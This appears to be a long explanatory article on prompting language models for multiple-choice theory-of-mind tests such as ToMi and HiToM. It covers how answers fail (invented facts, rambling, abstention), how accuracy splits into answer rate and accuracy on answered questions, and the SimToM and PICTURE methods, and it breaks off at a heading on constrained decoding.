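# Prompt engineering against hallucination and rambling on multiple-choice social reasoning tests

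## Social reasoning tests and how an answer fails

Social reasoning means inferring what people believe, want, feel or will do from a description of their situation. It depends on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others, including false beliefs. Researchers mostly use multiple-choice tests to measure social reasoning in language models. The model gets a short story, a question about someone in it and a list of answers, and a program checks whether the model chose the answer that the test counts as correct. Prompt engineering, which means revising the model's input until the output improves, can raise the score. The model may then be reasoning better about people, or it may only be making up fewer facts about the story or committing to an answer where it used to waver.

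### The tests

SocialIQA covers everyday situations. In one item, Alex spills the food she has just prepared all over the floor, and the question is what she will want to do next: taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. For *Social IQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) collected about 38,000 such questions from paid online workers, each with three options. Many of the wrong options are right answers to a different question about the same event, such as what Alex did beforehand, so they sound natural and stay on topic. People choose the answer marked correct 84 to 87% of the time.

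ToMi is narrower and more mechanical. It descends from the Sally-Anne test in developmental psychology, which Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, describe as a classic probe of theory of mind: Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to predict where Sally will look. This is a false-belief question, one whose right answer is what a character wrongly believes. (Gandhi and colleagues also complain of ambiguous items in both SocialIQA and ToMi.) A ToMi story runs like this one, which comes from Nathan Labenz and a co-author, in *Evaluating GPT-4 Theory of Mind Capabilities*, reworded slightly:

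1. Mia goes into the master bedroom.
2. Elizabeth goes into the staircase.
3. Emily goes into the staircase.
4. The tangerine is in the box.
5. Elizabeth leaves the staircase.
6. Emily likes the apple.
7. Emily moves the tangerine to the envelope.
8. Elizabeth goes into the master bedroom.

The keyed answer to "Where will Elizabeth look for the tangerine?" is "box". Under an unstated rule of the test, every character knows a plain statement of location such as line 4, so Elizabeth starts out believing that the tangerine is in the box. She leaves at line 5 and does not see Emily move it to the envelope at line 7. She does not learn of the move later, since Mia was never in the staircase and nobody speaks. Elizabeth therefore still believes that the tangerine is in the box. Mia and the apple are distractors.

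Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, added the distractors because an earlier set of generated stories was so regular that a few word-matching rules, with no tracking of who was where, scored 100% on it. They also ask six questions about each story. In the tangerine story, the questions are where the tangerine really is (envelope), where it was at the beginning (box), where Elizabeth will look (box), where Emily will look (envelope), and where each woman thinks the other will look (box both times). A model that always names the latest location gets two of the six right. Le and colleagues propose stricter scoring, which counts a story only if all six answers are right. Under it, the word-matching rules drop from 77.5% of questions to 36.5% of stories.

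HiToM tests reasoning about nested beliefs. The order of a question is the number of mental states nested in it, so a zero-order question asks where the object really is. A fourth-order question from *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) asks, "Where does Charlotte think Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is?" In the story, five people leave a hall one by one, William first, and two of them move the carrot before they go. Later, in a waiting room, Charlotte tells everyone that the carrot is in the green envelope, and Hannah privately tells Charlotte something else. The model chooses among fifteen containers and is given a note of rules, one of which is that characters tend to trust anyone who left the room later than they did. By that rule, William believes Charlotte's announcement. Everyone knows the order in which people left, so the others can work out what he believes,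 and the answer is the green envelope. Real people do not trust each other on this basis, and without the note the question would have no single right answer.

Random guessing gets about 6.7% of HiToM questions right. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, got just under 60%. Later models still lose accuracy as the order rises. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 99.6% on order zero and 46.7% on order four. Small open models do worse. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) report that three of them scored between 33 and 41% overall with a plain prompt.

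Two broader tests also come up often. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,860 questions in Chinese and English on 31 abilities, from taking a hint to spotting a faux pas, with two or four options each. *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) contains about 5,400 four-option questions. Their answers come from conversations in which language models played characters and wrote down each character's private thoughts.

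### Prompts and settings

A prompt is the input that guides a model's output. In *The Prompt Report*, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from a prompt template, which is fixed wording with gaps for each story and question. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples. A few-shot prompt contains some, which makes the input longer, and the choice of examples can shift the answers, according to *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models* (2024). In an early use of few-shot prompting, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, gave GPT-3 up to 35 solved SocialIQA questions before each new one. GPT-3 reached 55% accuracy, and going from 10 examples to 35 added only one percentage point. On ToMi, they offered only the object's two locations as options, so guessing would score 50%, and GPT-3 peaked at 60% on questions about mental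 states.

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, often because the prompt contains a phrase such as "think step by step". Reasoning models, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are trained to produce a long chain of thought by default. Models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Experimenters usually cap the number of tokens, and an output stops if it reaches the cap.

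Temperature sets how much chance enters the choice of each token. At zero the model should always take the likeliest one, and the same prompt should give the same output. In practice it may not. Labenz and his co-author sent one ToMi question to GPT-4 ten times at temperature zero and got "bathroom" five times, "bottle" three times, and "cupboard" and "unknown" once each. They also reran 20 questions that GPT-4 had missed, ten times each, and 48% of the new answers were right. Anyone who reran only the misses would have seen the score rise without touching the prompt. (A newer version of GPT-4 gave the same answer every time, but they tried it on only one question.)

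### Four failures on one question

The tangerine question illustrates four ways an answer can lose the mark. The indented outputs are invented examples, but the cases discussed beside them are real.

An output can go wrong on the facts before it gets to anyone's beliefs:

> Mia is in the master bedroom and will tell Elizabeth about the move. Elizabeth will look in the envelope.

Mia doesn't know about the move, and the story contains no conversation. "Hallucination" here means reasoning or answering from facts that the story and its stated rules do not support. Elsewhere the word usually means false statements about the real world, such as a wrong date of birth. He et al. found an example in GPT-4's work on HiToM. A character in the story sees a cat, but GPT-4 reasoned that the character had lied about the cat to distract everyone from his real plan.

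Wrongly doubting a fact does as much damage as inventing one. In a run by Labenz and his co-author, Isla moved a turnip while Ethan was in the same room, but GPT-4 wrote that there was no evidence he knew about it. In another story, a peach was in a cupboard and two people were in a crawlspace. GPT-4 concluded that they could not know about the peach because they were not where the cupboard was. When the experimenters changed "crawlspace" to "kitchen", it answered correctly. They guess that GPT-4 could not reconcile the cupboard with being in a crawlspace. If so, accurate knowledge of the world led it to hallucinate about the story. However, this is only one example, and the answer could also have changed by chance on a rerun.

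Rambling looks different:

> Elizabeth might look in the box. But she left early. Perhaps she suspects that Emily moved the tangerine. Then again, Emily likes the apple, so maybe the envelope…

It continues this way until it reaches the token cap, leaving no answer to score. Gong and colleagues print a real trace like this on a ToMBench question about why a manager nods to an employee. The model had to reason before it saw the options. It proposed encouragement, then a signal of support, then an attempt to influence a review, changing direction three times with the word "Alternatively", and it speculated about what the options might be. Once it saw the options, along with an instruction to choose by intuition, it picked the keyed answer. A model that rambles may therefore be able to pick the right option when pushed to choose, or it may only be able to guess.

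Abstention is shorter:

> There is not enough information to say where Elizabeth will look.

Abstaining can be the best reply in ordinary life, but it gets no credit on a ToMi question whose rules settle the answer. Hedging ("the box, or possibly the envelope") usually gets no credit either, because the scoring program requires a single option. Abstention often results from one of the other failures. In one story, Jackson is in the hall when the boots are in the bathtub, and GPT-4 doubted that he knew about the bathtub and answered "Unknown". The prompt had included the rule that all characters know such facts and an instruction to give a best guess in every case.

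The remaining failure is a definite answer from a faulty inference about belief:

> Elizabeth left before Emily moved the tangerine. It is now in the envelope, so she will look in the envelope.

Every fact in this output is correct, but it gives Elizabeth knowledge that only the reader has. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake in another example involving a peach. It wrote that Olivia had watched the peach go into the bucket, then wrote that she expected a search in the pantry. Models can also identify a character's belief correctly but fail to use it. SimpleToM, a two-option test, has separate questions about what a character knows and what the character will do. Saxena and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 99.4% of the mental-state questions correctly but only 28.9% of those about the resulting behavior.

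Labenz and his co-author sorted by hand the 68 answers that GPT-4 missed on 350 ToMi questions, and they blamed the answer key for 27 of them. Of the other 41, 13 came from mishandling a location that every character knew and 6 from putting a character in the wrong place. GPT-4 got the events right but the belief wrong in only 8. Most of the rest were too general, such as "garage" for a chest in the garage. These are two readers' judgments about a 2023 model, under a prompt they had already revised to prevent needless doubt, so the proportions should not be applied to other models. But they do suggest that a low score on a social reasoning test can come more from losing track of the facts than from difficulty reasoning about what others believe.

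### Accuracy as a product

Rambling and abstention leave nothing to score. Hallucination and faulty belief inference usually leave a definite wrong answer. An ordinary accuracy figure treats all of these alike, but it splits easily into two parts. Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones, and a the number of questions with no readable, definite answer. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucination, uses two measures: accuracy over all questions, c/(c+i+a), and accuracy over the attempted ones, c/(c+i). The answer rate is the share attempted, (c+i)/(c+i+a). Multiply the answer rate by c/(c+i), and c+i cancels:

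accuracy = answer rate × accuracy among answered questions

Suppose a model is given 100 questions, answers 80 and gets 68 right. Its answer rate is 0.80, its accuracy on the questions it answered is 68/80 = 0.85, and its overall accuracy is 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68.

Now suppose that a new prompt raises the score to 76. The model may still be answering 80 questions but getting 95% of them right, in which case its reasoning on those questions has improved. Or it may be answering 95 questions and getting 80% right. The score still rises by eight points, but accuracy among answered questions drops from 85% to 80%. All of the gain then comes from answering more often, and some of it may be luck, since a guess on a two-option question is right half the time.

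Real models differ in this way. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes hard factual questions about the world, not about people's beliefs. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of them correctly, and its later GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions, while o3 declined only 1.9%. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%.

Accuracy among answered questions can mislead too, because a model does not skip questions at random. If a more cautious prompt makes the model with 68 right out of 80 abstain on ten more questions, three of which it used to get right, it now has 65 right out of 70. Its accuracy rises from 85% to 93%, although it is no better at inferring anyone's beliefs. The only sign that the gain came from abstaining is the drop in the answer rate from 80% to 70%.

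## Prompts that state the rules of the story or the character's viewpoint

If a model loses marks by doubting or inventing facts about a story, its prompt can settle those facts in advance. Some prompts list the story's rules, such as who can see what. Others make the model work out what the character knows before it answers. The second kind often includes the rules as well, so it takes some care to find out which part helps.

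### Six assumptions for GPT-4

*Evaluating GPT-4 Theory of Mind Capabilities*, which Nathan Labenz and his co-author posted on the online forum LessWrong in 2023, is a well-documented example of listing the rules. Their first prompt contained little more than a ToMi story, the question and a request to explain the reasoning. GPT-4's explanations would place a character in a room and then, a few lines later, treat it as uncertain whether the character was still there. They also repeatedly left open whether people in the same room noticed each other's actions, as when Isla moved the turnip in front of Ethan, and whether events had happened that the story did not list. This uncertainty would be reasonable in a real house, where people wander off or look away, but ToMi's answer key assumes that characters stay where the story puts them, see what happens around them, and do nothing the story leaves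 out.

They then added six assumptions to the prompt. In paraphrase, with the failure that each one addresses:

1. Characters stay where they are until the story moves them. This targets the doubts about location.
2. Characters know who else is in the room and notice when someone leaves. Questions about nested beliefs depend on this, since Emily can only work out where Elizabeth will look if she saw Elizabeth go.
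3. When someone moves an object, everyone present sees it. This is a direct reply to the turnip error.
4. Characters know about everything that happens in their own location and nothing that happens elsewhere. The first half extends the turnip fix to all events, and the second half guards against giving a character knowledge that only the reader has.
5. Every character knows a plain statement of where an object is. A line such as "The tangerine is in the box" names no room, so GPT-4 had some reason to doubt that anyone in the staircase knew it.
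6. The list of events is complete. This rules out imagined events.

The rule that characters know nothing of events elsewhere can conflict with the rule that everyone knows where an object is. In the story about Jackson and the boots, GPT-4 wrote that nothing placed the bathtub in the hall, so it could not assume that Jackson knew about it. This reasonably applies the first rule but breaks the second, and the prompt does not state which takes priority.

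To limit hedging, the prompt also required GPT-4 to finish with its best guess, though it could explain any uncertainty in its reasoning. The guess had to be one lowercase word, as specific as possible and drawn from the story's vocabulary, between tags that separated it from the reasoning. This usually produced an answer that a program could score. One exception was a question about where Mila thinks William searches for a pineapple that he had moved while she was in the room. GPT-4 reasoned that Mila would not expect a search, because she already knew where the pineapple was, and answered "Nowhere".

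With this prompt GPT-4 got 81% of 400 questions right. Labenz and his co-author compare this with roughly 70% in earlier work, which they credit to Sap and colleagues, where GPT-4 got a zero-shot multiple-choice prompt on 400 ToMi questions. Luck in the choice of questions would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points between samples of that size. Their full sorting of the first 350 questions shows which errors survived the instructions aimed at them:

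| Result | Questions | Share | Part of the prompt aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 282 | 80.6% | |
| Answer key judged to be wrong | 27 | 7.7% | None |
| Mishandled a location that everyone knows | 13 | 3.7% | Everyone knows plain statements of location |
| Events right, belief wrong | 8 | 2.3% | Characters know only what happens where they are |
| Answer too general | 7 | 2.0% | Give the most specific answer possible |
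| Character in the wrong place | 6 | 1.7% | Characters stay where they are |
| Other | 7 | 2.0% | |

Leaving aside the disputed keys, 26 of the 41 errors involved a stated location, a character's whereabouts or an answer that was too general, even though the prompt contained an explicit instruction about each. In one story, Mason leaves the sunroom and comes straight back before Hannah moves the underclothes. GPT-4 noted his return but still concluded that he was absent for the move. The instructions may have made such errors rarer, but Labenz and his co-author give no score for their first prompt to compare with this one.

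It is also unclear how much of the 11-point gain came from the rules, because the new prompt differed from the earlier work in two other ways. It asked for written reasoning and replaced a choice between options with a one-word answer. The change of answer format probably made the task harder, because it left less room for lucky guesses. Asking for reasoning probably helped. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 1,000 ToMi questions with the two options listed and no rules. GPT-4 scored 66.5% with a plain prompt and 74.4% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and told it always to pick an option. The test used a corrected version of ToMi, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but reasoning could account for much of the 11-point gain.

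### SimToM: removing what the character does not know

The main proposal in *Think Twice* is a two-step method named SimToM. It takes its idea from simulation theory, the view in philosophy and psychology that people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's position. The following ToMi story, reworded slightly, comes from Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, who use it to compare SimToM with a method of their own:

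1. Liam enters the front yard.
2. Jackson enters the front yard.
3. Owen enters the front yard.
4. The radish is in the crate.
5. Liam leaves the front yard.
6. Owen moves the radish to the bottle.

The question is where Liam will look for the radish, and the options are "crate" and "bottle". SimToM first sends the model the story without the question and asks it to output only the events that Liam knows about. For ToMi, this prompt includes rules much like those of Labenz and his co-author: characters know what they do and what happens in the room they are in, and they stop knowing about a room once they leave it. The correct output is lines 1 to 5. A separate prompt then contains only those lines, tells the model that it is Liam, and asks the question. Without line 6, the prompt gives no reason to choose the bottle.

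Wilf and colleagues tested SimToM on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama-2 models. GPT-4's overall score on ToMi rose to 87.8%. The largest change was on simple false-belief questions like the one about Liam, where GPT-4 scored 2% with the plain prompt and 95% with SimToM. Its accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.8% on true-belief questions, which ask about a character whose belief is correct. They also used BigToM, a two-option test that Gandhi and colleagues built from stories written by GPT-4. GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% with step-by-step reasoning to 81.6% with SimToM, while GPT-4 stayed at about 95%.

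Putting both steps into one prompt cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 81% to 59%, perhaps because the prompt still contained the events the model was supposed to ignore. Asking for general reasoning in one prompt and an answer in the next gave only 32%, so using two prompts was not enough by itself. When paid annotators did the filtering instead of the model, GPT-3.5 answered 96% of the false-belief questions correctly. Most of SimToM's remaining errors on these questions therefore seem to come from the filtering.

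Part of the gain may be unrelated to viewpoint. The Llama-2 models often declined to answer, and Wilf and colleagues used a prompt for SimToM's answering step that included an instruction not to complain about missing information, which their plain prompt lacked. They report only accuracy, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement over the plain prompt came from the models answering more often.

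SimToM can also cause hallucination. When Wilf and colleagues tried it on 30 questions about real-life situations, there was often nothing to remove, and GPT-3.5 filled in the character's thoughts instead. Asked about someone who had not replied to a romantic message, it suggested that the person was busy with schoolwork, which turned out to be the key to the answer. In another case, it described a character's perspective in detail, based on a premise that was not in the text.

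Results on newer models are less impressive. In 2026, Saxena and colleagues compared several prompting methods on three small open models and four tests. SimToM was the best prompt in only one of the twelve combinations of model and test, raising Qwen-2.5-7B from 40.5% to 45.6% on OpenToM, which uses longer stories. On HiToM, Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.4% with a plain prompt, 47.5% with the best prompt that had no solved examples, and 60.3% when it was shown solved questions from the same group of stories.

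### PICTURE: stating what the character does not know

Jeon and Lee think that removing events can cause errors. The model has to output a subset of the story without explanation, and anything it drops by mistake isn't available when it answers. On the radish story, GPT-3.5 kept only Liam's arrival and departure, dropped the line about the crate, and then answered "bottle".

Their method, PICTURE, keeps the whole story in the prompt, along with SimToM's rules and the question. The prompt asks which events Liam does and does not know about, and tells the model to think step by step. GPT-3.5 went through the radish story line by line, noting that Liam knew the radish was in the crate but did not know that Owen had moved it. A follow-up prompt asked it to choose an option based on this reasoning, and it chose the crate.

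Before testing PICTURE, Jeon and Lee checked that such statements help when they are correct. They edited ToMi stories by adding "[character] does not know that" before every event the character had missed. Models did much better on the false-belief questions and no worse on the true-belief ones. PICTURE depends on the model itself writing these statements correctly, which GPT-3.5 mostly did. In a sample of 50 false-belief questions, it wrongly treated a missed event as known in 9 cases with SimToM and 1 with PICTURE, and a known event as missed in 15 cases with SimToM and 3 with PICTURE.

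Jeon and Lee ran PICTURE on ToMi, BigToM and FANToM, a test in which someone leaves a group conversation and later returns. Across these three tests and four models, it beat the best rival prompt by an average of 7.3 points on false-belief questions. They also ran three more recent open models. Overall accuracy on ToMi, in percent, was:

| Model | Plain prompt | Step by step | SimToM | PICTURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
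| GPT-3.5 | 68.5 | 65.2 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 78.9 | 79.4 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.4 | 63.9 | 76.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.1 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 82.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.8 | 61.8 | 73.6 | 85.2 |

(These overall scores are safer to use than the split by type of belief, which does not quite add up. GPT-4o with PICTURE supposedly scored 90.5% on false-belief questions and 91.1% on true-belief questions, but its overall score implies slightly under 90% on the two together.)

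On BigToM, SimToM did worse than a plain prompt with two of the three newer models. Gemma-3-12B, for example, scored 70.6% with the plain prompt, 59.6% with SimToM and 93.5% with PICTURE. PICTURE helps less when the question does not depend on an event that a character missed. With GPT-3.5, it added about two to six points on ToMBench questions about intentions, desires and non-literal language. On HiToM's fourth-order questions, it raised accuracy from 26.0% to 32.7%, which is still low. One probable reason is that the prompt is about what a single character knows, while a nested question involves several characters.

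PICTURE does not prevent factual mistakes either. Of 50 wrong answers GPT-3.5 gave on ToMi with PICTURE, 80% contained a mistake about what the character knew. In one story, Emma is in the lounge while Alexander moves some peas, and she leaves two lines later. GPT-3.5 wrote that she had left before he moved them.

To see whether the exact wording matters, Jeon and Lee replaced the question about what the character knows and left the rest of the prompt alone. They ran each version on ToMi with GPT-3.5:

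| Replacement | False-belief accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Six ways of asking what the character does and does not know | 82.3–83.5% | 74.1–77.5% |
| Misleading: give the incorrect answer for the character's perspective | 69.5% | 68.2% |
| Misleading: completely ignore what the character thinks | 76.7% | 71.3% |
| Irrelevant: it's a beautiful day | 57.8% | 70.7% |
| Irrelevant: a remark about a good restaurant nearby | 57.2% | 69.4% |

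Rephrasing the question made little difference to false-belief accuracy, which suggests that the instruction's content matters more than its wording. However, the standard wording was the best of the six, with 77.5% overall accuracy against an average of about 75% for the other five. Oddly, the misleading instructions did better on false beliefs than the irrelevant ones, perhaps because even an order to ignore the character's perspective draws attention to it. Overall accuracy was only about 3 to 7 points higher with the right question than with a comment on the weather.

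### Shoes-of-Others: choosing the first words of the reply

SimToM and PICTURE suit stories in which somebody misses an event. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method intended to work also for conversations and for questions about emotions or desires. The experimenter begins the model's reply with one sentence, which for the radish story would be "Let's put ourselves in Liam's shoes," and the model continues from there. This is known as prefilling. Because a model chooses each token based on the text so far, it tends to continue as if it had written the opening itself.

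They tested three open models on ToMATO and on the four-option English questions in ToMBench, where guessing would score 25%. They also tried the same sentence as an ordinary instruction at the end of the prompt, and "Let's think step-by-step" as a prefilled opening. The results for questions about one person's mental state were, in percent:

| Model and test | Plain prompt | Shoes sentence as instruction | Step-by-step prefilled | Shoes sentence prefilled |
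|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ToMATO | 65.5 | 67.1 | 65.1 | 67.6 |
| Mistral-7B, ToMBench | 49.3 | 50.5 | 48.1 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, ToMATO | 54.9 | 51.6 | 64.0 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, ToMBench | 49.2 | 46.0 | 54.6 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3-70B, ToMATO | 81.4 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3-70B, ToMBench | 66.0 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 68.0 |

The large gains are all on Llama-3-8B, and more than half of each came from prefilling "Let's think step-by-step", a phrase that doesn't mention anyone's viewpoint. For the 70B model, prefilling the sentence was only 0.4 points better than including it as an instruction. OpenAI's models do not let users set the start of a reply, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini could be tested only with the instruction. It slightly lowered both models' averages on ToMATO and lowered GPT-4o mini's score on ToMBench from 60.2% to 56.3%.

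Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the shoes sentence makes the written reasoning reflect more accurately how the model reaches its answer. When GPT-4o mini judged pairs of outputs, those that opened with the shoes sentence tended to win more often on the kinds of question where the sentence also raised accuracy. They acknowledge that such a judge can be biased. They also found that longer reasoning was not reliably more accurate, so the method does not seem to work just by making the model write more.

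Another explanation is that the opening affects whether the model gives a usable answer at all. Replacing the character's name with "others" lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on ToMATO from 62.8% to 29.4%, and the clumsier "Let's put ourselves in shoes of others" lowered it to 16.2%. That last figure is well below chance, and bad reasoning about feelings does not usually push accuracy that low. It is more likely that many outputs ended without a readable choice. If so, accuracy varies between openings partly because the opening changes how often the model gives a readable answer.

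### Do the rules give the answer away?

Some of these prompts arguably supply part of the reasoning that the test is supposed to measure. In the Sally-Anne test, the child has to work out, without being told, that Sally cannot know what happened after she left. A model that succeeds only when the prompt includes the rule that characters are unaware of events in other locations may just be good at following instructions.

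The usual defense of stating the rules is that they describe conventions that the question writer took for granted and that a reader can't infer just from understanding people. ToMi's stories are not much like ordinary life, and Labenz and his co-author say they needed to see examples before they understood what the test required. HiToM's note of rules meets the same need. In it, He and colleagues even state that characters tend to lie. The conventions also differ between tests, so the method in *Social World Models* (2025), which converts stories into structured records of what each person perceives, needed separate instructions for different tests.

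This defense works better for some rules than for others. A person could reasonably doubt that the list of events is complete, that people stay where they were last seen, or that everyone knows where the tangerine started out, so telling the model these things removes an ambiguity. But people generally don't know what happened in a room after they left it, in stories or in life, and a model with a working theory of mind should not need to be told that. Even when told, the model still has to keep track of who was where and apply the rule to the right person, so the rule alone does not give away the answer.

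Wilf and colleagues checked whether the rules alone could explain SimToM's success on ToMi by adding them to the ordinary prompts for GPT-3.5. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Prompt | False belief | True belief | Factual questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 67.3 | 54.3 | 100 | 68.6 |
| Plain, with rules | 71.5 | 48.3 | 94.5 | 66.8 |
| Step by step | 34.0 | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.1 |
| Step by step, with rules | 78.8 | 48.0 | 79.5 | 66.6 |
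| SimToM | 81.0 | 51.0 | 100 | 72.8 |

They conclude that the rules make no real difference. The overall scores seem to support this, but the separate scores for false-belief and true-belief questions do not. With step-by-step reasoning, the rules raised false-belief accuracy by 45 points and lowered true-belief accuracy by almost 30. In ToMi, a character with a false belief looks for the object in its original place, and a character with a true belief looks in its latest place. With the rules, GPT-3.5 seems to have named the original place much more often, whether or not the character had seen the move. This would happen if the rules made the model less likely to assume that characters knew about the move, without making it much better at telling who had seen what.

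Step-by-step reasoning averages 55.8% across the two kinds of belief question, and 63.4% once the rules are added to the prompt. SimToM averages 66.0%, so its lead shrinks from about ten points to under three when the other prompt has the same rules. For this model on this test, most of the apparent benefit of taking the character's viewpoint may come from knowing the rules.

Jeon and Lee also report that the rules give other prompts no significant advantage, but this evidence is only partly independent, because their figures for the plain and step-by-step prompts with rules almost exactly match those of Wilf and colleagues and probably come from the same runs. They add one new comparison, in which a prompt that asks for a plan before the solution scored 66.3% without the rules and 68.0% with them. Their experiment with irrelevant wordings is more informative. Those prompts still contained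 the rules and asked for step-by-step thinking, yet GPT-3.5 got only about 57% of the false-belief questions right, compared with 79% in the similar run by Wilf and colleagues. The reason is not clear, but the prompts differ in wording and in how they collect the answer, and either could matter. PICTURE's lead over its own irrelevant versions is better evidence that thinking about viewpoint helps than SimToM's lead over a prompt with no rules.

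The instructions for BigToM are harder to defend as conventions. SimToM's prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tells the model that the story contains an unexpected event and that the last sentence may reveal whether the character notices it. If the character doesn't notice it, the model is told to keep only the sentences before the event. This describes how BigToM's stories are built, so it would be of little use on a story with a different structure.

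A prompt can go further and supply the character's belief. On SimpleToM, Llama-3.1-8B could identify what characters knew but not predict what they would do. When Saxena and colleagues added a reminder of the character's mental state, the model's accuracy on the behavior questions rose from 28.9% to 63.2%, though it still got more than a third of these two-option questions wrong. They gave this help deliberately, to separate recognizing a belief from using it, and they caution that such a gain does not prove the model already had all the necessary knowledge.

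## Getting one answer out and reading it correctly

A model that has worked out a character's belief can still lose the mark if the scoring program cannot tell which option it chose. Experimenters' methods for dealing with this range from asking for a letter to running software that blocks every token except the option letters. Most experiments on these methods use exam questions, arithmetic or word puzzles instead of stories about people, so their results are only a rough guide to how well the methods work on social reasoning tests.

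### Asking for a letter only

The simplest prompt gives the story, the question and the lettered options, and asks for one letter and nothing else. An output that complies is cheap and easy to score. But it contains no written reasoning, so the model has to settle where Elizabeth will look before it writes its first token. (Reasoning models are an exception if they write their chain of thought separately, before the visible reply.)

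Small models have often failed to pick one option, or picked one regardless of the question. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, asked 26 small open models whether various facts, misconceptions and stereotypes were true. The options were yes, no, unsure and prefer not to answer. Thirteen models chose A, which stood for "yes", nearly every time, although "yes" was correct for only about 5% of the statements. When Khatun and Brown shuffled the options, 11 of those 13 still chose A. Six other models produced mostly unusable output, and some of them listed and explained every option without picking one.

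Those models date from 2023 or earlier. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) found much better compliance in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It tested them on 5,700 exam questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. When the models were told to answer exactly in the form "Answer: [label]", a pattern-matching program failed to extract an answer from only 0.6% of their outputs.

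### Asking for reasoning and then a tagged answer

A prompt can instead ask for reasoning first and then a last line in a fixed form, such as "Answer: B". This line separates the model's choice from any options it mentions in its reasoning. The method fails if the model runs out of tokens before reaching that line, words it differently, or gives an answer that contradicts its reasoning.

Molfese and colleagues had four people read 1,000 outputs, 250 from each of four prompts. The prompt that asked only for the tagged answer produced 5 outputs with no valid answer, compared with 29 for the prompt that asked for reasoning first. Among those 29 outputs, 11 contradicted themselves, 10 reached the 512-token cap, 7 were irrelevant (for example, concluding that none of the options was right) and 1 was a refusal. One contradictory output contained an explanation that most Venus figurines come from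 Europe, followed by "Answer: B. Africa".

The order of the reasoning and the answer matters as much as the tag. Many programs request answers in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, here one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that GPT-3.5 in JSON mode put the answer field before the reason field in every response on one puzzle. A model writes from left to right, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

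Some interfaces leave no room for reasoning. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave GPT-4o-mini 100 hard math problems. It solved 60% with free step-by-step reasoning, but only 10% when forced to reply through a function call, a structured message meant for another program. With the function call, it typically filled in the fields without writing anything first.

### Comparing the option letters as first token

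Before writing a token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In first-token scoring, the experimenter supplies the question and options, looks up the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, and counts the most probable letter as the model's choice. The model does not have to write anything, and the method always produces an answer.

Ranking the answer letters by probability produces an answer even if the model was not going to choose a letter. Its reply might begin with "Sure" or a refusal instead, and the letters share whatever probability is left. In 17 of Khatun and Brown's 26 models, the four letters had a combined probability of zero, to the precision they report, so ranking them would compare letters that the model was almost certain not to write.

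Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the top-ranked letter differs from the answer the model writes. They tested six models of the Llama-2 and Mistral families, which are now several generations old. Part of the test used 414 opinion-survey questions, each asked with ten different orders of the options. The smallest Llama-2 model had a mismatch rate as high as 66%, partly because it often refused to give an opinion. They also used MMLU, the exam questions from which MMLU-Redux derives, with an instruction to give only a single letter:

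| Model | First-token choice differs from written answer | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

First-token scoring gave every model a lower score, but the differences in accuracy understate how often the two methods disagree. For Mistral-7B v0.1, the two scores are less than a point apart even though the methods disagree on about one question in seven, because many of the disagreements cancel out in the total. Anyone using first tokens to study which belief questions a model gets wrong would often be looking at the wrong questions.

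First-token scoring is also sensitive to details of the prompt. When Wang and colleagues included a made-up example ending in "Answer: C", first-token scoring of Llama-2-70B picked C about 85% of the time on the survey questions, while the written answers were spread more evenly. First-token scoring also hid the fact that Llama-2-7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, because it assigned a choice each time. It could hide refusals on a social reasoning test with sensitive stories too.

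### Constrained decoding

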